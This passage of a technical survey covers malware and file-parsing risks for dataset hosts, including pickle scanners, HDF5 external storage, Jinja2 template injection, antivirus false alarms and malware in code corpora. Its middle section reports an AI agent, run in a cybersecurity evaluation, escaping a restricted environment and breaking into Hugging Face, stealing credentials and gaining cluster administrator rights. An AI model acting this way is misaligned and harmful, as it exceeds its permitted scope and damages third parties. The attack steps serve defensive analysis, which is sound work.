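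ModelShield runs each file in an isolated process instead of using static analysis. It records the file's requests to the operating system and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. This explains both its lack of false positives and its 37 misses in the table. In 23 of the missed files, the code ran but did nothing harmful, and often only printed a message. Whether those should count as misses depends on whether "malicious" describes what a file does or what its author has shown it could do. A payload that waits for a particular date or needs software missing from the test machine would also escape detection. Ali and Case recommend using both methods, which seems right because static analysis can find code that has not yet run.

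### Forbidden lists and allowed lists

A list of forbidden functions can never be complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that it would have to include every dangerous function in practically every Python library. To demonstrate the problem, the company uploaded a malicious pickle to Hugging Face, and the scanners there did not detect it. An attacker can also test a file against the public scanners before uploading it, and only needs to find one function that they all overlook.

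An allowed list instead blocks any function that nobody has considered. Trail of Bits approves an import only if it cannot lead to code execution, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further or start another round of deserialization. The company examined 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most used the same few imports, so a short list was enough. In the company's own test, the new Fickling mode caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the harmless ones. The test was fairly easy, because the harmless files came from the same kind of popular repository as the files used to build the list, and the company made the malicious files by inserting payloads into the harmless ones.

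Less typical files cause more trouble. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked 95 of the 252 harmless models in Kellas and colleagues' test, and people who cannot load their files tend to turn the protection off. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, turned it off for all their users because flair's models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. To try to solve this, Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions its models should need, and allows only those. It still blocked 51 harmless models, just over half as many as PyTorch's loader.

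Allowed lists can fail too. An attacker might combine several approved functions into something harmful, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on these loaders. The software that enforces the list can also have bugs. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55705 · Trailofbits · Fickling* (2026) describes a flaw that made earlier versions of Fickling skip the allowed list.

For pickled datasets, a list of allowed functions is the better choice. A file of photographs and labels, such as CIFAR-10, needs little more than the functions that rebuild arrays, so a strict list should block few harmless files. Harmless and malicious loading scripts, however, use many of the same functions, so a list would either block both or let both through, and telling them apart requires tracing how data moves through the script.

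## Data files that make the reading program disclose or run something

A data file that holds only numbers, text and the location of more data will pass a scanner that searches for dangerous functions. It can still do harm if the program that reads it opens that location, evaluates text as a formula, or misreads the file's structure. In July 2026, an AI agent got into Hugging Face using a file location and a formula, a year after the company had removed loading scripts from its library.

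### Data stored outside the file

An HDF5 file can describe an array whose values are stored in another file. This feature, called external raw storage, is useful in laboratories, where an instrument might write its readings straight to disk and a researcher could then add a small HDF5 file that describes them, without copying several terabytes. It dates from HDF5 1.0.0 in November 1998, according to The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*.

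A program reads such an array in four steps:

1. It opens the HDF5 file and reads the array's header, which gives the array's shape, the type of its values and where the values are.
2. It finds the path of another file in the header, instead of a position in the same file.
3. The HDF5 library opens that other file. The library runs inside the program, so it can open anything the program can.
4. The library reads the bytes, treats them as values of the stated type and passes them to the program.

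The other file can contain something other than measurements, such as text. If it starts with "KEY" and the header describes the values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the program receives 75, 69 and 89, the codes for those letters. Anyone who sees the numbers can turn them back into text.

This usually achieves nothing on a researcher's own laptop, because the only person who sees the contents already has them. A dataset host, however, shows the rows to the public. The uploader chooses the path, the host's worker process has permission to read the file there, and the dataset's page displays that file's contents. This happens without any of the uploader's code running or the HDF5 library malfunctioning.

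An HDF5 file can also refer to other files through external links, which point to an object in another HDF5 file, and virtual datasets, which assemble one array from parts of several files. Blocking external raw storage only in the uploaded file is therefore not enough, because that file could link to a second file that uses it.

Model files can carry the same references. Vulners' *Keras has a Local File Disclosure via HDF5 External Storage* describes how a malicious model weights file could make Keras read any local file the user could read. The attacker would still need a way to see what Keras had loaded, which a public dataset viewer provides.

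### Text that the program evaluates

A template is text with gaps that a program fills in. In Jinja2, a common template tool for Python, double braces mark the gaps, and the tool evaluates the expression inside them. For example, it replaces `{{ 7*7 }}` with 49.

The Python library fsspec, which reads files from many kinds of storage, can present pieces of a few large files as if they were thousands of small ones. It needs a list that gives each piece's address, starting position (the offset) and length. Instead of writing thousands of nearly identical entries, a provider can write a template that generates them.

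Template injection turns this convenience into a way to run code:

1. The attacker uploads settings that have a template expression in a field where a number should be, such as an offset.
2. The reading program passes the field to Jinja2 before checking that it is a number.
3. Jinja2 evaluates the expression. Expressions can look up the attributes of Python objects, and by going from one object to the next an attacker can reach Python's built-in functions, including one that runs text as code.
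4. That function runs the attacker's code with the reading program's permissions.

As with a pickle, checking the result is too late, because any code has already run. The program should require a number from the start and reject anything else. Jinja2 has a restricted mode that blocks the risky attributes, but a host has little reason to evaluate strangers' templates at all. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, suggests that operators put 7*7 in double braces in a data field and check that the service shows those characters and not 49.

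### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that its models carried out the intrusion while trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. The models worked through software agents, though Hugging Face describes them as a single agent.

The agent first tried to make a Hugging Face worker contact the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can obtain its own credentials. The Datasets library fetches only from addresses on an allowed list, so it rejected the attempt with the error "not an hf path", according to Hatagale. The security company Elastic also reports that the list blocked the agent's attempts to use remote addresses, and that the agent then turned to files on the worker itself.

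It uploaded valid HDF5 files whose headers contained local paths. One path pointed to a special file where Linux lists a process's environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts. Hugging Face stored secrets and access tokens in these variables, as many companies do. Other paths pointed to the worker's source code. The worker read these files and returned their contents as dataset rows. The list of allowed addresses did not prevent this because opening a local file doesn't require fetching anything from an address.

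The source code presumably helped the agent find the next weakness. The agent put a Jinja2 expression containing Python code in the offset field of an fsspec list, and the worker ran the code.

The agent had no direct connection to the worker, so it also used datasets to retrieve the results. It uploaded settings, the worker processed them, and the output went into a dataset that the agent controlled. The agent then read that dataset through Hugging Face's public programming interface and prepared the next upload.

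Code on the worker could contact the metadata service directly, so the agent got cloud credentials from the address that the library had refused to fetch. According to Hatagale, the agent went from running code on one worker to having administrator rights over several clusters (the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services) in about thirteen hours. Some of the mistakes that made this possible had nothing to do with datasets. For example, several clusters shared a powerful credential.

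**Scale and damage.** Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The animated replay released with it contains 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day, with 7,677 on 11 July. The total includes the agent's work on other companies' machines, and the agent spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agent's actions failed. Hatagale counts 56 that sent data out.

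The extracts in Tildes' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* include the company's view that a capable human could have exploited the same flaws. The agent's advantage was that it could keep trying through thousands of failures, which also hid the attempts that worked. Hosts can therefore no longer rely on attackers not bothering to try obscure features of rarely used formats.

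According to the version of the timeline on Tildes, the only customer content the agent accessed was a set of solutions to hacking tests, stored in five datasets. Schneier on Security quotes a more cautious version, in which the names and files of the five datasets only "suggest a connection" to those tests. The agent also read records of searches on the dataset server. It gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, which could have exposed everyone who installs the company's libraries, but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes.

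These findings come from the victim's own investigation and depend on the logs that survived. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that some data may have left the victim's systems even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction.

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face mistakenly blamed a remote-code loader instead of the HDF5 read. Press coverage, including *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026), repeated the mistake. The timeline corrected it and traced both the HDF5 read and the template injection to a single loader, which acted on a dataset's settings.

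The correction matters to operators of similar services. An operator who relied on the first account might have disabled custom loaders and assumed that this closed one of the two attack routes, but a worker that followed external references would still have exposed its secrets.

**Repairs.** By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the paths that the agent used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on which programs can start in its clusters. It changed how its own processing software handles external references in HDF5 files, which did not require a new version of the HDF5 library, according to Heber. The company also blocked its containers, the isolated environments in which programs such as the workers run, from reaching the metadata service. This block would limit the damage from a weakness that has not been found yet.

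### Whether HDF5 was at fault

Some later accounts, including a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described the file disclosure as an HDF5 vulnerability. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, objected. The uploaded files were valid, and the library read them as documented and ran no code from the attacker.

The group instead calls the incident a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without access to a resource gets a program that has access to use it for them. Here the deputy was Hugging Face's worker. The HDF Group's practical argument is strong, because a company that responded by updating its HDF5 library would have been just as exposed as before.

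*HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) notes that h5py, a widely used Python package for HDF5, had no direct way to enforce a ban on external references, so the mistake was still easy to make. The package's maintainers considered checking each array possible but laborious, and recommended opening files from strangers in a sandbox, a restricted environment. The developers of Keras and of Hugging Face's service both overlooked external storage, so other developers probably will too. A safer default would protect people who have never heard of the feature.

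Heber accepts much of this. He writes that "working as designed" does not settle the matter, and proposes a profile, or group of settings, for untrusted files. Under this profile, the library would refuse to open anything outside the file unless the application allowed it. Removing the feature would break work that depends on it. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, The HDF Group asks developers which outside references they need and which protections would not interfere with their work.

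Heber and Pourmal's audit, which covers evidence up to 27 August 2026, still lists these controls as proposals. *HDF5 beyond the file*, The HDF Group's summary of the audit, warns readers not to assume that anyone has adopted the proposed measures or shown that they work. Until the library offers such a profile, each host has to build its own.

### Mistakes in the parser

External storage and templates are features that attackers misuse. A parser flaw is a mistake in the code that interprets a file's structure, and attackers often trigger one with a file that breaks the format's rules.

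The HDF5 library is written in C, which does not automatically check whether a program stays within the memory it has reserved. Suppose a header gives the length of a list as 10, so the library reserves room for 10 entries, but another field makes it copy 1,000. The extra 990 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The program will probably crash, though a carefully made file can sometimes make it run code instead. Heber and Pourmal found that older versions of the library repeatedly used sizes, counts and positions from a file without checking them.

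They also found that the developers had written some checks as assertions, conditions that a program tests during development but that released versions may leave out. It is still unknown how many released versions lack a check they need.

Opening a suspicious file in an inspection tool is also risky, because the tool has to parse the file. In version 1.14.1-2 and earlier, a malicious file could trigger a memory error in h5dump, HDF5's official tool for printing a file's contents.

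**Parquet schemas.** Parquet readers have had flaws in how they handle a file's schema, the description of its columns. In the 2023 PyArrow flaw, CVE-2023-47248, the schema could contain a pickled definition of a custom column type, which PyArrow opened automatically. In April 2025 Apache reported CVE-2025-30065, a flaw in parquet-avro, part of its Java software for Parquet. A schema could include the name of a Java class, a template for program objects, and parquet-avro would create an object of that class. What an attacker could do with this depended on which classes the program had available. Apache restricted the allowed classes in version 1.15.1.

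**File names.** A flaw in Hugging Face's Datasets library could disclose files from a user's own machine. A folder of images often comes with a table that lists each image's file name and caption. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), the library added this name to the folder's path without checking it properly. A file name can include "../", which means "go up one folder", so a malicious table could direct the library to a private file elsewhere on the disk. When the user saved or uploaded the dataset, the library copied that file's contents into it. Someone who removed blurry pictures from such a dataset and republished it could therefore have also published a private key.

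OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) lists the flaw as affecting versions up to 5.0.0 and rates its severity as medium (6.9 out of 10). Hugging Face has fixed it.

Unpacking a malicious archive can overwrite files outside the destination folder. A ZIP or TAR archive can contain a file whose name includes "../" or an absolute path. A program that doesn't check these paths will write the file there, perhaps replacing a script that runs when the user next logs in. Python's own TAR reader has refused such files by default since version 3.14.

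A symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another location, can have the same effect even if every name looks harmless. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) describes a case in which the Datasets library followed links that an attacker had placed where it was about to unpack files. The attacker needed access to the same machine, so the flaw mainly put people on shared servers at risk.

A decompression bomb is a small file that expands enough to fill the disk or memory when a program unpacks it. ZIP's usual compression method can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte archive can expand to roughly 10 gigabytes. Archives nested inside the archive can multiply the expansion further.

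An HDF5 file can cause similar trouble without any compression. Heber and Pourmal describe a flaw in Keras, which reserved memory for an array according to the shape in the file's header. A tiny header can specify a million rows and a million columns of 4-byte numbers, which would need 4 terabytes. Limiting the size of uploads does not help with either problem. The reading program has to limit how much it produces, and it should count the bytes as it goes because the sizes recorded in the file may be false.

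### Containing the program that reads the file

Chizhik compares a service that processes outside data to a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests programmers' code. The comparison is a good one because a public CI runner has to be secured against hostile code, and a dataset worker should be too.

A worker that converts datasets needs to read the uploaded files and its own software, and to write to one output folder. It does not need other users' data or the rest of the host's source code. If that data and code are not on the machine, or the worker's account cannot open them, an external reference to them fails.

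File permissions alone would not have protected Hugging Face's tokens, because a Linux process can normally read its own environment variables. Hatagale adds that every program the worker starts also inherits these variables. The tokens should not have been in the worker. A separate program can hold the credentials, fetch the upload and store the result, so that the process that parses the file has no credentials to steal.

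Hosts lose little by rejecting paths outside the repository, since a path on the provider's computer is meaningless on the host's. References to other files in the same repository are more reasonable, and a host could allow them if it checks where they really lead. For example, the loader for ONNX, a model format that can keep large arrays in separate files, rejects symbolic links and hard links (second names for an existing file) because either could look like a file in the right folder while giving access to one elsewhere.

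For HDF5, SecureLayer7 advises programs to check the number of external files listed in an array's header and refuse the array if there are any. Programs can do this without opening those files. Heber and Pourmal point out that the result can be out of date if someone swaps the file before the program reads it. They recommend running the check on the same open file that the program will read, and checking again when the library follows a reference. The check should also cover external links and virtual datasets.

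HDF5 can also load plugins, which are code that handles unusual compression methods. Applications can turn off plugin loading, and a service that accepts public uploads should do so unless it needs and trusts a specific plugin. TensorFlow 2.17.0 searched for these plugins in an unprotected location, which could let someone with limited access to the machine gain more access.

**Isolated conversion.** Each conversion should run in a fresh environment with no network access and with limits on time, memory and output. The host should delete the environment afterwards. Hatagale recommends blocking access in the network itself, because an attacker who can run code inside an application can bypass a list of allowed addresses kept there.

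A worker with no network access can still leak data, because its normal output goes to a page that the uploader can read. The agent at Hugging Face used that channel from its first successful read. A host cannot close this channel without giving up previews, so keeping secrets away from the worker matters more than blocking its connections.

Isolation software also has flaws, and this agent had escaped from one restricted environment before it reached Hugging Face. But an attacker who breaks into a worker that holds only the attacker's own dataset gains very little and needs another flaw to get further.

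Heber and Pourmal advise any service that still follows external references in strangers' files, and has access to sensitive local files, to contain the problem before its next job and within 24 hours of discovering it. Individual users can similarly limit their exposure by converting an unfamiliar HDF5 file to Parquet in a container with no network connection or access to their home folder, then working from the Parquet copy.

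## Antivirus scanning by dataset hosts

Hosts can also check uploads with ordinary antivirus software. This software relies mainly on signature scans, which compare files with byte patterns or hashes from known malware. One program can check scripts, pickles, photographs and archives, so antivirus scanning is probably the cheapest broad check available. It is good at recognising previously analysed malware but much worse at detecting new malware.

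### How a signature scan works

Hugging Face uses ClamAV, a free antivirus scanner from Cisco. ClamAV's manual describes it as "designed especially for e-mail scanning", which may help explain why it poorly handles data files much larger than email attachments.

Suppose a provider uploads a ZIP archive that contains some photographs and a Windows program. The scan goes roughly like this:

1. Unpack the file. The scanner recognises the ZIP format and extracts the contents. If it finds another archive inside, it unpacks that too.
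2. Compare hashes. A hash is a checksum like those that the Datasets library uses. The scanner looks up each file's hash in a list of known malware. A match is very strong evidence, but changing a single byte of the malware gives it a new hash.
3. Search for byte patterns. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* defines a pattern as a fragment of the malware's body, with wildcards for any bytes that vary between copies. According to ClamAV's *Extended signature format*, each signature also specifies a type of file and a position in the file, and either can be "any".
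4. Apply rules. ClamAV can combine up to 64 patterns with "and", "or" and minimum counts. For example, a rule might require both a ransom note and part of the code that encrypts the victim's documents. A harmless file is unlikely to contain both.
5. Report a verdict. This is either the name of the signature that matched or "OK".

"OK" means only that nothing matched in the data the scanner examined.

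### What Hugging Face does with the result

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file in a repository at each commit (saved change). Each file then gets a badge that marks it as clean or infected. A missing badge can mean that the file is still waiting to be scanned or that the scan failed. If any file is unsafe, visitors see a warning for the whole repository.

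Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". This works for an honest owner whose computer was infected, but an attacker has no reason to follow the advice. A file deleted in a new commit also remains in the repository's earlier versions unless the owner removes it from those.

Some hosts are stricter. OpenClaw, which distributes add-ons called skills for AI agents, immediately blocks downloads of any skill its scan classifies as malicious, and it rescans every active skill daily. Blocking suits a collection of small programs better than a collection of web text, where it would stop users from downloading many harmless files.

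Repeated scans are useful because a scanner may not be able to detect malware until after someone has uploaded it. In 2023 a Hugging Face employee wrote that the company scanned each file only once and was considering periodic re-scans. An older version of Hugging Face's malware page listed visits to a repository as another trigger for scanning, but the current version mentions only commits. A clean badge on a dataset that nobody has changed for years may therefore be based on an old list of signatures.

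Cisco now provides the scanning of all public files on Hugging Face and has extended ClamAV to detect malicious pickles.

In October 2025 Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs. VirusTotal (2025) presented this as covering both models and datasets. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) described more than 2.2 million public repositories as "continuously scanned", but the check is only a hash lookup. When someone visits a page, Hugging Face looks up the files' hashes in VirusTotal's database and shows the verdict if VirusTotal has analysed an identical file before.

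The lookup is fast, and it keeps file contents private because Hugging Face sends only the hashes. It should work well against an attacker who uploads a well-known trojan unchanged. But a provider who has just created a Parquet file will usually have the only copy, so VirusTotal will have no verdict on it.

### What other hosts document

Other hosts publish much less about their scanning. Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, bars content that links to malware, according to *What content is not suitable for Zenodo*. Neither that page nor *Content*, Zenodo's list of common questions about uploads, mentions virus scanning. Kaggle and ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models and datasets, seem to publish no description of any scanning of datasets, though they may still do it. Alibaba's cloud business sells a scanner for stored files, which ModelScope may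 or may not use.

Commercial data marketplaces also seem to publish little about malware scanning. The closest commercial example is Flywheel, a platform for managing research data. According to Flywheel's *Malware Scanning during Bulk Import*, the import scan covers files uploaded by one method but not by several others. Since version 23.0.0, sites that have turned on a separate storage scan also check every new file in the background. A customer who knew only that Flywheel "scans for malware" could not tell whether a particular file had been scanned.

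The Australian Data Archive's *Checking Files and Folders for Viruses and Malware* recommends that depositors scan everything themselves before uploading it, and adds that even free software is better than nothing. These scans can catch an accidental infection, but they don't protect against a depositor who wants to spread malware.

### When ordinary text matches a virus

In October 2024, the provider of OmniCorpus-CC, a large dataset drawn from web pages, found that Hugging Face had marked three of the dataset's Parquet files as unsafe, reporting the virus Win.Trojan.Javel-1. In the forum thread *One parquet file of my dataset was marked unsafe*, the provider wrote that a local ClamAV scan of one of the files returned "OK". VirusTotal also found nothing.

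The home scan is weaker evidence than it looks, because ClamAV apparently skipped the file for being too big. The scan summary shows that ClamAV read 469.64 MB and scanned 0.00 MB.

Another thread, *One of my datasets was marked unsafe*, contains a better explanation. A Hugging Face employee decoded the same signature and found that it matches the phrase "KREATIVITY FOR KATS" anywhere in any type of file. The user's dataset contained books from Project Gutenberg, including a short story by Fritz Leiber with that title. The phrase presumably also appears in a real virus. OmniCorpus-CC probably contained the phrase too, since the story is freely available online.

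The user with the Gutenberg dataset had worried that a trojan on their own computer was adding malicious code to their files. They had scanned the data with two other antivirus programs, which found nothing. They eventually got rid of the warning by deleting the harmless short story from the training data and uploading everything again.

Similar matches occurred in OSCAR, a collection of web text in many languages. When GetzPro asked in *Unsafe Files* why the dataset had unsafe files, the same employee decoded two of the signatures. One was a warning not to remove the diskette, displayed by an old virus called Disk Killer. It appeared in a Polish article about computer viruses. The other was a threat from a scam email, which a blogger had quoted to mock it.

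ClamAV has since removed many old signatures, a change it announced in November 2025 (ClamAV, 2025). The main signature file shrank to about half its earlier size of 163 MB. The removal may have eliminated some false alarms, although the signature for Javel-1 could still be in use. In a follow-up notice, ClamAV (2025) promised to restore signatures if they are needed.

In another false alarm, Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, reported a severe threat in a German MP3 clip from Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings. According to *Trojan in common_voice dataset*, Hugging Face scanned the clip with ClamAV and found nothing. The name of the supposed trojan ended in "!ml", which Microsoft generally uses for detections by a machine-learning model. Such a model estimates whether a file resembles malware, so there may have been no specific phrase that triggered the alert and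 could be decoded.

The same thread describes matches that were correct but not dangerous. Files in the CodeParrot dataset, which contains a large part of the code on GitHub, set off several malware signatures because they included the source code of malware. This code was stored as text, so loading the dataset would not run it.

A scanner can also mark files as unsafe because of its own errors. The Chinese text collection MNBVC once had 267 files marked as unsafe, and the "virus" for each was an error message about the scanner failing to write to a file. After a new scan, 27 files were still marked, according to *Why our dataset have unsafe files*.

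In most of these cases the provider had to ask for help on a public forum. The person who started the thread *Problems with automatic virus scanning using ClamAV* asked whether there was any way to repeat a scan or remove a flag.

### Chance matches and blind spots in large files

Compressed data looks almost random to a scanner that cannot unpack it, so short patterns can appear in it by accident. In N random bytes, a particular sequence of n bytes appears about N/256ⁿ times on average. For a file of 470 MB, about the size of the one from OmniCorpus-CC, this gives:

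- about 28 matches for a three-byte pattern
- about 0.1 matches for a four-byte pattern
- almost none for an eight-byte pattern

The ClamAV database had about 8.7 million signatures in October 2024. Even if each were an eight-byte pattern that could match anywhere, the chance of an accidental match in this file would be about 1 in 4,500. Accidental matches are therefore mainly a problem for signatures with few fixed bytes. Chance cannot realistically explain a match with the 19 characters of "KREATIVITY FOR KATS", so that text must have been in the file.

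*Dataset flagged as unsafe due to false positive* describes Parquet files that Hugging Face flagged under a rule for malicious pickles. Chance is a more likely explanation for this match. The rule's name includes STACK_GLOBAL, a one-byte pickle instruction that imports a function. That byte would occur nearly two million times in 470 MB of random data. The rule presumably requires other patterns as well, but those may also be short.

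The user scanned the files with ClamAV at home and found nothing. The rule's name ended in "UNOFFICIAL", a label that ClamAV adds to signatures from outside its official database. An ordinary installation would not have had the rule, so the clean result does not show whether the files matched it.

Compression can hide malware from a scanner. ClamAV's manual lists ZIP, TAR and gzip among the formats the scanner unpacks, but not Parquet or Zstandard, a compression method common in large text collections. ClamAV can still search the raw bytes of such a file, but a signature will match only if compression has left the relevant bytes unchanged.

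Whether they survive compression depends on the method. Snappy, the usual choice for Parquet, replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies and leaves much of the remaining text readable, which is probably why the title of the cat story remained visible. Zstandard usually encodes the remaining text as well. The same table could therefore set off an alarm if its provider saves it with Snappy but not with Zstandard.

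Scanners also limit how much data they process, partly to guard against decompression bombs. The table compares the defaults in ClamAV's *clamd.conf* with the limits in Alibaba Cloud's *OSS malicious file detection*.

| Limit | ClamAV default | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a single file | 100 MB | 500 MB |
| Total data from an archive | 400 MB | 1 GB |
| Levels of nested archives | 17 | 5 |
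| Number of files in an archive | 10,000 | 1,000 |

ClamAV also stops scanning after two minutes by default. Operators can raise these limits, and Hugging Face evidently has, because it flagged a 470 MB file. The employee set both size limits to 4,000 MB when testing the OSCAR files. The Polish file was 308 MB on disk and expanded to more than 1.3 GB during the scan, so a provider who tested it with the default settings would have got a different result.

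ClamAV cannot scan files larger than 2 GB, whatever its settings. On the page for DeepCode AI's *Malware-Prediction*, Hugging Face labels a 3.8 GB CSV file "Safe". The label does not show whether Hugging Face scanned the file in pieces or with another tool, or whether ClamAV skipped it.

A skipped file can easily look clean. By default, ClamAV does not raise an alert when a file exceeds a limit. Open Build Service's *clamav document maxsize.patch*, a note for Linux users, warns that the scanner will mark such a file as "OK". ClamAV also does not report encrypted archives by default, even though it cannot scan their contents without the password. A host could fix much of this by showing a separate badge for files it has not fully scanned.

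### How many alerts are real

As with pickle scanners, even a very accurate antivirus program will raise mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare enough. Suppose a host has 1,000,000 clean files and 10 malicious ones. Its scanner detects 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.01% of the clean ones:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, about 1 in 12, are real, and the scanner misses one malicious file. Detecting every malicious file would add just one true alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 50 false ones.

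Hugging Face shows a warning for the whole repository if a single file is flagged, which helps explain why so many big datasets have warnings. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 clean files (a hypothetical rate) and false alarms were independent of each other, a repository with 1,000 clean files would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. With 10,000 files, the chance would be 63%. The chance is probably higher for web text, because it includes many articles that quote viruses and scams.

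People get used to the warnings. One participant in the OSCAR discussion said they already ignored such warnings if the number of flagged files seemed reasonable for the dataset's size. They also thought the red warning would scare off companies.

The same participant suggested letting the dataset's maintainers inspect the flagged row and dismiss the warning. The Hugging Face employee objected that checks would be pointless if maintainers could approve their own files. A good compromise would be to keep the warning visible but add the maintainer's explanation and the matching text, so users could judge for themselves. Another user worried that too much detail might help attackers avoid detection. This is a weak objection in ClamAV's case, because anyone can download and decode its signatures.

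A host could also have its own staff check the alerts. In the example above, 109 alerts for a million files is manageable, and decoding the "KREATIVITY FOR KATS" signature took a single command. Reporting the false alarm to ClamAV also helps other users, although its developers usually need at least 48 hours to publish a change.

### Repositories used as download sites

Warnings on Hugging Face would not have helped the people who installed the fake security app TrustBastion, because they never saw the repository's page or any badge on it. According to Bitdefender's record of the network traffic, the app contacted the attackers' own server for its update, received a link to a file in a Hugging Face dataset, and downloaded the file directly.

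*Hugging Face Repositories Used to Spread Android RAT* (Stahie, 2026) summarised Bitdefender's findings on 30 January. Bitdefender criticised Hugging Face for apparently having no meaningful filters on uploads other than ClamAV scanning. It did not report whether ClamAV had flagged any of the files. The file in the captured download was only 4.8 MB, so its size would not have prevented a scan.

That download was on 25 November 2025, about a month after Hugging Face added the VirusTotal lookups. The attackers produced a new version of the app roughly every 15 minutes, so the exact file would rarely have been in VirusTotal's records, and a hash lookup had little chance of detecting it. Matching byte patterns might have worked better if the versions shared enough code. Bitdefender found that the versions behaved alike and requested similar permissions, and it recommends monitoring an app's behavior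 over relying on hashes.

A host can look for other signs. This repository had random-looking names, held an installable phone app and changed more than 200 times a day. The captured request was also labeled as coming from Android, while people who download training data mostly use computers. These signs don't prove that a repository is malicious, but together they would justify a closer look, and the host could suspend downloads in the meantime.

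The security company Acronis found two more campaigns, run by other attackers, that used Hugging Face repositories to deliver password stealers and other malware, according to SecurityWeek.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI model that had more than 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it. The copy came with a script that downloaded a password stealer from another location and ran it. A signature scan of the repository could examine only the script, because the stealer was stored elsewhere. This was a model repository, but the same method would work with a dataset if users followed instructions to run a script.

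### Malware collected for research

Some datasets contain malware because researchers need examples of it to train programs that detect it. Hosts have carried such collections for years. In 2015, Microsoft provided half a terabyte of data for a malware classification contest on Kaggle, and by 2018 more than 50 research papers had cited the dataset (Microsoft, 2018).

The safest option is to share only measurements of each file, such as its size and the functions it imports, as the earlier EMBER collection did. But researchers need the files themselves to test new measurements.

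*SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes a dataset of measurements for nearly 20 million Windows programs, along with 9,919,251 complete malware files. Harang and Rudd left out the harmless programs themselves because of possible copyright problems. They "disarmed" each malware file by setting two header fields to zero. Windows uses these fields to identify the kind of machine and environment a program is for, and will not start the program without valid values.

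Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) acknowledges that a skilled attacker could restore the malware samples to working order or learn from them. The company argues that attackers can get malware more easily elsewhere, and that the samples are old enough for most antivirus programs to recognise. It also expects the servers that once controlled them to be gone. This argument is reasonable for old samples but would not justify publishing malware that defenders have not yet seen.

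Disarming a malware file changes its hash, so a scan for the original's hash will miss it. Harang and Rudd still name each file by its original hash, so researchers can look up what others know about it. Most of the malware's code is unchanged, so a scanner that unpacks the file could still match byte patterns. A host might therefore raise millions of alerts for a useful research collection, or none if it checks only hashes.

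Hosts have to tell research from attacks by other means. GitHub's *Active malware or exploits* policy allows people to post malware for research but forbids them to use the site to deliver malicious programs to victims. SOREL-20M is easy to recognise as research because Amazon's registry of open data describes the dataset's contents and names Sophos AI as the organisation in charge. A small, little-known research group would find it harder to show that its purpose was legitimate, especially if it shared working samples. It could disarm the files, describe them clearly on the dataset card and keep them in archives that the usual loading function does not unpack.

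## Screening text and code corpora for malware and concealed content

Builders of large source-code datasets accidentally include malware because they copy millions of repositories from GitHub and cannot read most of the files. Antivirus scans remove some of it, and quality filters incidentally remove more. Neither does much to remove invisible characters that disguise what a program does, or non-malicious code with security flaws.

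### Why code collections contain malware

People publish a lot of malware. Security researchers post exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. *MASCOT* (2025) describes a dataset of malware source code that researchers built by searching GitHub for the names of malware families and related words in several languages. They read each repository's description to confirm that it was malicious and contained actual code. They also looked for more malware by the same people and for modified copies by others. Even so, they expected to find only a small part of what exists, since malware authors rarely release their source code.

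Other malware probably gets in by accident. A web shell, for example, is a script that an attacker leaves on a hacked web server to run commands there through a browser. If the site's owner uploads a copy of the whole site to GitHub, the web shell goes with it.

The main reason to remove malware is that a model could learn to write it. Removal also keeps the data from setting off users' antivirus software. But people who build defences need examples of malicious code. *MASCOT-Android* (2026) describes models that learn to recognise malware repositories from their README files, which requires README files from real ones. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) uses 30 malicious open-source packages from past attacks, along with test cases made by adding malware to ordinary packages.

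A builder can also keep the malicious files and label them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) presents a dataset of 67,453 skills for AI agents, each with a security verdict. It includes skills that people have confirmed to be malicious, with sensitive content removed from the files. Labels let users drop the flagged files to get clean training data or keep them to build a detector. They also give attackers a convenient list, but attackers can already search GitHub as *MASCOT* did. Labelling therefore seems better than deletion for a collection that many people will reuse.

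### The malware scan in The Stack v2

The Stack v2 is a collection of code in more than 600 programming languages. BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, created it and used it to train the StarCoder2 models. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), most of the code came from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code. The project then removed near-duplicates, masked personal data such as names and passwords, and deleted files that contained answers to the tests it planned to use.

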